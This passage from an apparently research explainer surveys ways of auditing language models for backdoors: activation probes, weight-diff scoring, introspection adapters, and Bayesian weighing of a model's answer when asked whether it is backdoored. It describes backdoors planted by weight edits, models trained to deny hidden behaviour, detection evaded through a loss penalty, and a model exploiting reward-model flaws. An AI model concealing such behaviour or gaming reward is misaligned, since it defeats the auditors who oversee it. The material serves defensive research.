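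$$v = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left[h(q, \text{yes}) - h(q, \text{no})\right]$$

and its score for a new prompt $x$ is $v \cdot h(x)$. The model never answers the questions, so the score isn't a self-report.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), such probes reached an AUROC above 99%. This means if you picked one prompt that activates the backdoor and one that doesn't, the probe would score the first higher more than 99% of the time. The questions contained no information about the trigger.

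The probe detects a trigger only when it is in the prompt, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for auditing one beforehand. Once an attacker sends the trigger, the probe can flag the prompt, and the auditor can find the trigger by deleting parts of the prompt until the behavior stops.

A direction that detects a backdoor doesn't necessarily control it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations. A direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than random directions. One built from the trigger worked better, but an auditor would need to know the trigger to build it.

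The steering test is compatible with the 2024 result, because a probe can respond to a side effect of the trigger that doesn't help produce the payload. *LLM Forensics* studied a backdoor whose payload was a switch of language. The features that detected the trigger without controlling the payload were often in the attention and MLP blocks, while removing features from the residual stream, which carries information between layers, could stop the switch.

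Probes based on questions may also work less well on other models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors, including a probe that uses a follow-up question to the model. Every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs than on models prompted to lie. These tests were of lying rather than backdoors, but they suggest caution about a probe that has succeeded only on one set of sleeper agents.

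### Backdoors with no poisoned examples

Microsoft researchers demonstrated in November 2026 that backdoors can also be made by editing a model's weights directly, with no poisoned examples. The leakage scanner would then have no memorized examples to extract, and reversal training would have no pairs to swap. Testing guesses would still work in principle, since the model responds to its trigger, but no training would have made the model more likely to guess it. The trigger might exist in the model only as a detector, which Goel and colleagues compare to a hash function.

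The edited weights would remain as evidence. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that AI agents could spot suspicious edits, but reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared fine-tuned models, including some with backdoors, to their originals neuron by neuron and found that the comparisons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviors. An auditor can't make this comparison without knowing which model the suspect model came from.

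## What an auditor can conclude from the model's answer

An auditor who asks a model whether it has a backdoor must decide how much weight to give the answer. Even if poisoned models answer yes more often than clean ones, a backdoor may still be very unlikely after a yes answer.

### Weighing a yes or a no

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and 60% of backdoored models and 10% of clean models answer yes when asked whether they have one. These rates are made up, and much more favorable to the auditor than the results on Gemma. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and 60 of those answer yes. Of the 99,900 clean models, 9,990 also answer yes. So only 60 of the 10,050 models that answer yes have a backdoor, about 0.6%.

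The general rule is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{yes})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{yes})} = \frac{P(\text{backdoor})}{P(\text{clean})} \times \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{backdoor})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{clean})}$$

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 60/10, or 6, for a yes, and 40/90, or about 0.44, for a no. What the auditor should believe afterward depends heavily on how suspicious they were to begin with:

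| Chance of a backdoor before asking | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 40% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 86% | 31% |

An auditor might start with a 50% estimate that the model has a backdoor if users had already complained that it sometimes writes insecure code for no obvious reason. If the model then answered yes, an extensive search would be justified. A no would still leave nearly a one-in-three chance of a backdoor.

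Asking the model the same question again adds less evidence than independent answers would, because every answer comes from the same weights. If five yeses were independent, they would multiply the odds of a backdoor by $6^5 = 7{,}776$ and raise a prior probability of 0.1% to 89%. However, a clean model that fine-tuning has made too agreeable will probably say yes all five times.

Measured likelihood ratios can be much lower than 6. When Shenoy and colleagues used their adapter to look for deliberate underperformance, a report of it had a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 (33.0% against 15.8%). Such a report would raise an auditor's suspicion from 50% to 68%, or from 0.1% to 0.2%.

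If an auditor starts with a 0.1% probability that a model has a backdoor, raising it to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. None of the yes-or-no results on backdoors come close to that ratio, but if the model reports a trigger and it works when the auditor tries it, that evidence might be strong enough.

### Testing a trigger that the model names

If the SUDO model names SUDO, the auditor doesn't have to take its word for it. They can add SUDO to harmful requests, count how often the model complies, and repeat the test on a clean model, ideally one with the same base and similar fine-tuning. If $g(s')$ is again the increase in the payload rate when the auditor adds the string $s'$, the number to look at is

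$$D(s') = g_{\text{suspect}}(s') - g_{\text{clean}}(s')$$

For SUDO, the first term is about 0.65. The second should be near zero, since a clean Llama hasn't been trained to respond to the word. A general jailbreak would raise both terms, so its effect would mostly cancel out.

Hughes and colleagues found this kind of contrast in models poisoned to label harmful messages as safe. In three of the models, the planted trigger produced the wrong label for 83% to 100% of harmful messages, and no string stood out like this in the matching clean models.

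The final test needs fresh prompts, because an auditor who tries many guesses will find some that work by luck. Shen and colleagues try each guess on ten requests, and their SUDO model complies with 14.5% of harmful requests even without the trigger. A useless string therefore has just under a 1% chance of succeeding at least five times out of ten, so an auditor who tries 200 useless strings should expect about two to look promising.

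If the model denies having a backdoor, the auditor has no trigger to test. To confirm the denial, they would have to show that no input produces a payload, and they asked the model because that search is impossible. A clean model would deny having a backdoor, but so would a poisoned model that can't report its backdoor or was trained to hide it. If the model names a trigger that fails the test, the auditor has ruled out only that string, and the model may still have a backdoor.

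An auditor can't confirm a reported behavior, such as "I sometimes answer in French", without the trigger, but the report gives them a payload to watch for. Shen and colleagues' method needs a payload to start. An auditor could use a reporting adapter to list possible payloads, then search for a trigger for each one. Many of these searches would be wasted because adapters often describe behaviors the model doesn't have.

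Even a large $D(s')$ doesn't prove that anyone planted the trigger. Fine-tuning can have unintended side effects, as when a backdoor trained on phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump. Careless fine-tuning, without malicious intent, might also make a model stop refusing after certain phrases. The clean model wouldn't show this behavior unless it had been through the same fine-tuning. The developer may also have added the condition deliberately, for example as a fingerprint.

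To show that someone planted the trigger, the auditor needs evidence of how the model was made, such as training examples that pair the string with the payload. Whether the trigger was planted matters for finding the attacker, but much less for deciding whether to use the model, because a phrase that reliably causes harmful answers is a problem either way.

### What each method requires

| Method | Model's weights | Training data | Knowledge of the payload | Other models |
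|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in a chat | No | No | No | A clean model, to compare answers |
| Reversal training, then guessing and testing (Shen and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| SAR (Kutsyk and Zieliński) | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Introspection adapter (Shenoy and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Hundreds of models fine-tuned from the same base |
| Leakage scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Yes | No | In part | None |
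| Trying tokens one by one (Hughes and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | None |
| Reading changes in the weights (Khilar) | Yes | No | No | The base model and about five clean fine-tunes |

The developer of a model can in principle use all of these, and can also train a clean control without the suspicious data. That advantage shrinks if the attacker works for the developer. Hughes and colleagues argue in their companion post that because training data is easy to check, defenders should expect an attacker to have hidden the evidence, for instance by deleting the poisoned examples after training. Reversal training and SAR would then have no useful data.

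A company that downloads a model has the weights but usually not the training data. It can run the leakage scanner immediately. It can also use an introspection adapter if someone has already built one for the right base model. Shenoy and colleagues have released theirs, and applying an adapter takes little work compared with building one.

Both the introspection adapter and Khilar's method can miss a backdoor that was already in the base model. The adapter described such behaviors less than half as often, and Khilar's method subtracts the base model's weights, which would hide the backdoor completely.

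An outside evaluator with chat access can ask questions, observe the model's behavior and test strings that might be triggers. An investigating agent limited to chat identified the hidden behavior in 35.5% of the runs by Sheshadri and colleagues, partly because some of the behaviors, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Trying tokens one by one is possible through a chat window, but testing about 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts each would take 3.6 million answers. If the model denies having a backdoor and nothing odd turns up, the evaluator can report only that they didn't find one.

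### Whether the auditor has to know the attacker's aim

Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing its purpose. By a good backdoor they mean one that leaves the model's capabilities and ordinary behavior intact, since a normal audit would catch any other kind. They give two reasons for their claim. First, every model has countless harmless triggers like "Respond Spanish:", so a search for conditional behavior in general would mostly produce false alarms. Second, a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for won't find it.

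An auditor learns little by asking whether any input makes the model behave differently, because even an honest clean model should say yes. The question has to be about some kind of harm for the answer to be informative.

For one of their backdoors, Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special word in the prompt. The strongest version for each of six base models did so in 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him. They call this the stealthiest attack in their collection because searching for tokens won't reveal it, and no other method will unless the defender already suspects the target.

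But some methods don't require the auditor to know the aim, often because they compare the suspect with other models instead. Khilar takes the difference between the suspect's weights and the base model's, then measures how strongly this difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts the raw score $a(t)$ of each token $t$ into a standard score, using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that token's scores in several clean fine-tunes:

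$$z(t) = \frac{a(t) - \mu(t)}{\sigma(t)}$$

The method ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, without running the suspect model. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token was "ledger".

"Respond Spanish:" shouldn't stand out in this ranking, because the base model and its clean fine-tunes respond to it too. Comparing against these models therefore removes most of the harmless conditional behaviors that worry Hughes and colleagues. They would object that defenders often have no model they can trust to be clean, which they also assume in their own experiments. So part of the disagreement is about whether a real auditor would have such a model.

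Their second reason doesn't hold for the simple backdoors researchers have tested so far. These backdoors often leave traces in the weights and in the leaked text that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner searches.

Attackers may be able to remove such traces. When Khilar added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed on all eight resulting models, but their backdoors still worked every time.

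Khilar also summarizes cryptographic proofs that some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient auditor, even one who has the weights. These proofs cover certain simple networks and image models whose weights the attacker constructs directly. If a similar proof held for language models, asking a model whether it has a backdoor wouldn't help, because running the model and reading its answer is an efficient test. The poisoned and clean versions would have to answer yes at practically the same rate. Backdoors learned from poisoned data may be different. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that if training can install a trigger detector, someone with the weights can reconstruct it.

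Deciding whether a recovered condition is harmful requires some idea of what harm would look like, but that idea can be quite general. An auditor who suspected only that a model was biased against somebody could ask it about a thousand public figures, and Musk would probably be on the list. The claim that defense is impossible without knowing the aim therefore seems too strong.

### Models trained to deny their behavior

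The calculation with 60% and 10% assumes that nobody has interfered with the model's answers. Someone who can plant a backdoor can probably also train the model to deny it. Suppose this training cuts the share of poisoned models that say yes from 60% to 5%, while clean models still say yes 10% of the time. A yes then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so it is evidence against a backdoor. A no has a ratio of about 1.06, which raises a 50% probability of a backdoor to only 51%. The auditor can't tell from the answer which rates apply.

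Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to confess. Before this training, the models often confessed readily. The researchers used an automated system to write prompts that drew out confessions, had another model remove anything revealing from the answers, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. The models then confessed far less often, even when given new prompts. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, worked better than ordinary fine-tuning.

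Models trained on demonstrations of a behavior reported it less often than models trained on documents describing it. This is a problem for auditors because poisoned examples are usually demonstrations.

An auditor can try to get around a model's denials by making it write the user's side of the conversation. With chat alone, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent rarely found the backdoor that makes models favor Anthropic researchers. When a tool made the models write the user's messages, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. These models had learned to conceal the behavior, but apparently only when writing as the assistant.

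The second model had learned the behavior from demonstrations, with the training loss computed only on the assistant's messages. So leaving the user's text out of the loss doesn't always stop a model from leaking a semantic trigger, perhaps because the assistant's answers also contain hints about who is asking.

Pressing a model to confess can produce false confessions. When Sheshadri and colleagues also added an "honesty" direction to the models' activations, the models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. This raises the yes rate of clean models too, so the likelihood ratio may not improve. On the hardest models, which were trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, the agent was less successful with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone.

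### Backdoors that nobody intended

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers built to test whether hidden behaviors can be detected. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal representations. A behavior that emerged gradually from ordinary training could be spread more widely across those representations. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested only supervised fine-tuning, but harmful behavior can also emerge from reinforcement learning.

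Failures probably carry over to real audits better than successes do. Hughes and colleagues consider their own backdoors unrealistic in several ways, but argue that if a defense fails on simple backdoors, it is likely to fail on sophisticated ones too.

Backdoors can arise unintentionally in experiments. Nobody chose the Python-string format that brought out misbehavior in Dubiński and colleagues' models. Such a backdoor is easier to audit in one respect, because nobody has trained the model to deny it. But the auditor can't work from a guess about an attacker's aim, because there is no attacker, and no training example pairs the full trigger with the full payload.

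Reports are also less complete when a model's behavior goes beyond its training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński's model that brings up German nationalism was trained only to answer number prompts with former German place names such as Danzig. According to their judge, SAR described the broader tendency in only 13 of 500 answers and the introspection adapter in 37. Other correct reports described behavior close to the training data, such as using "Danzig" instead of "Gdańsk".

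Shenoy and colleagues found something similar in a model with 52 habits that exploited flaws in a reward model. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of these habits with the adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a habit it had learned by generalizing, not through direct training. The model never reported the habits' shared aim of getting a high score from the reward model.
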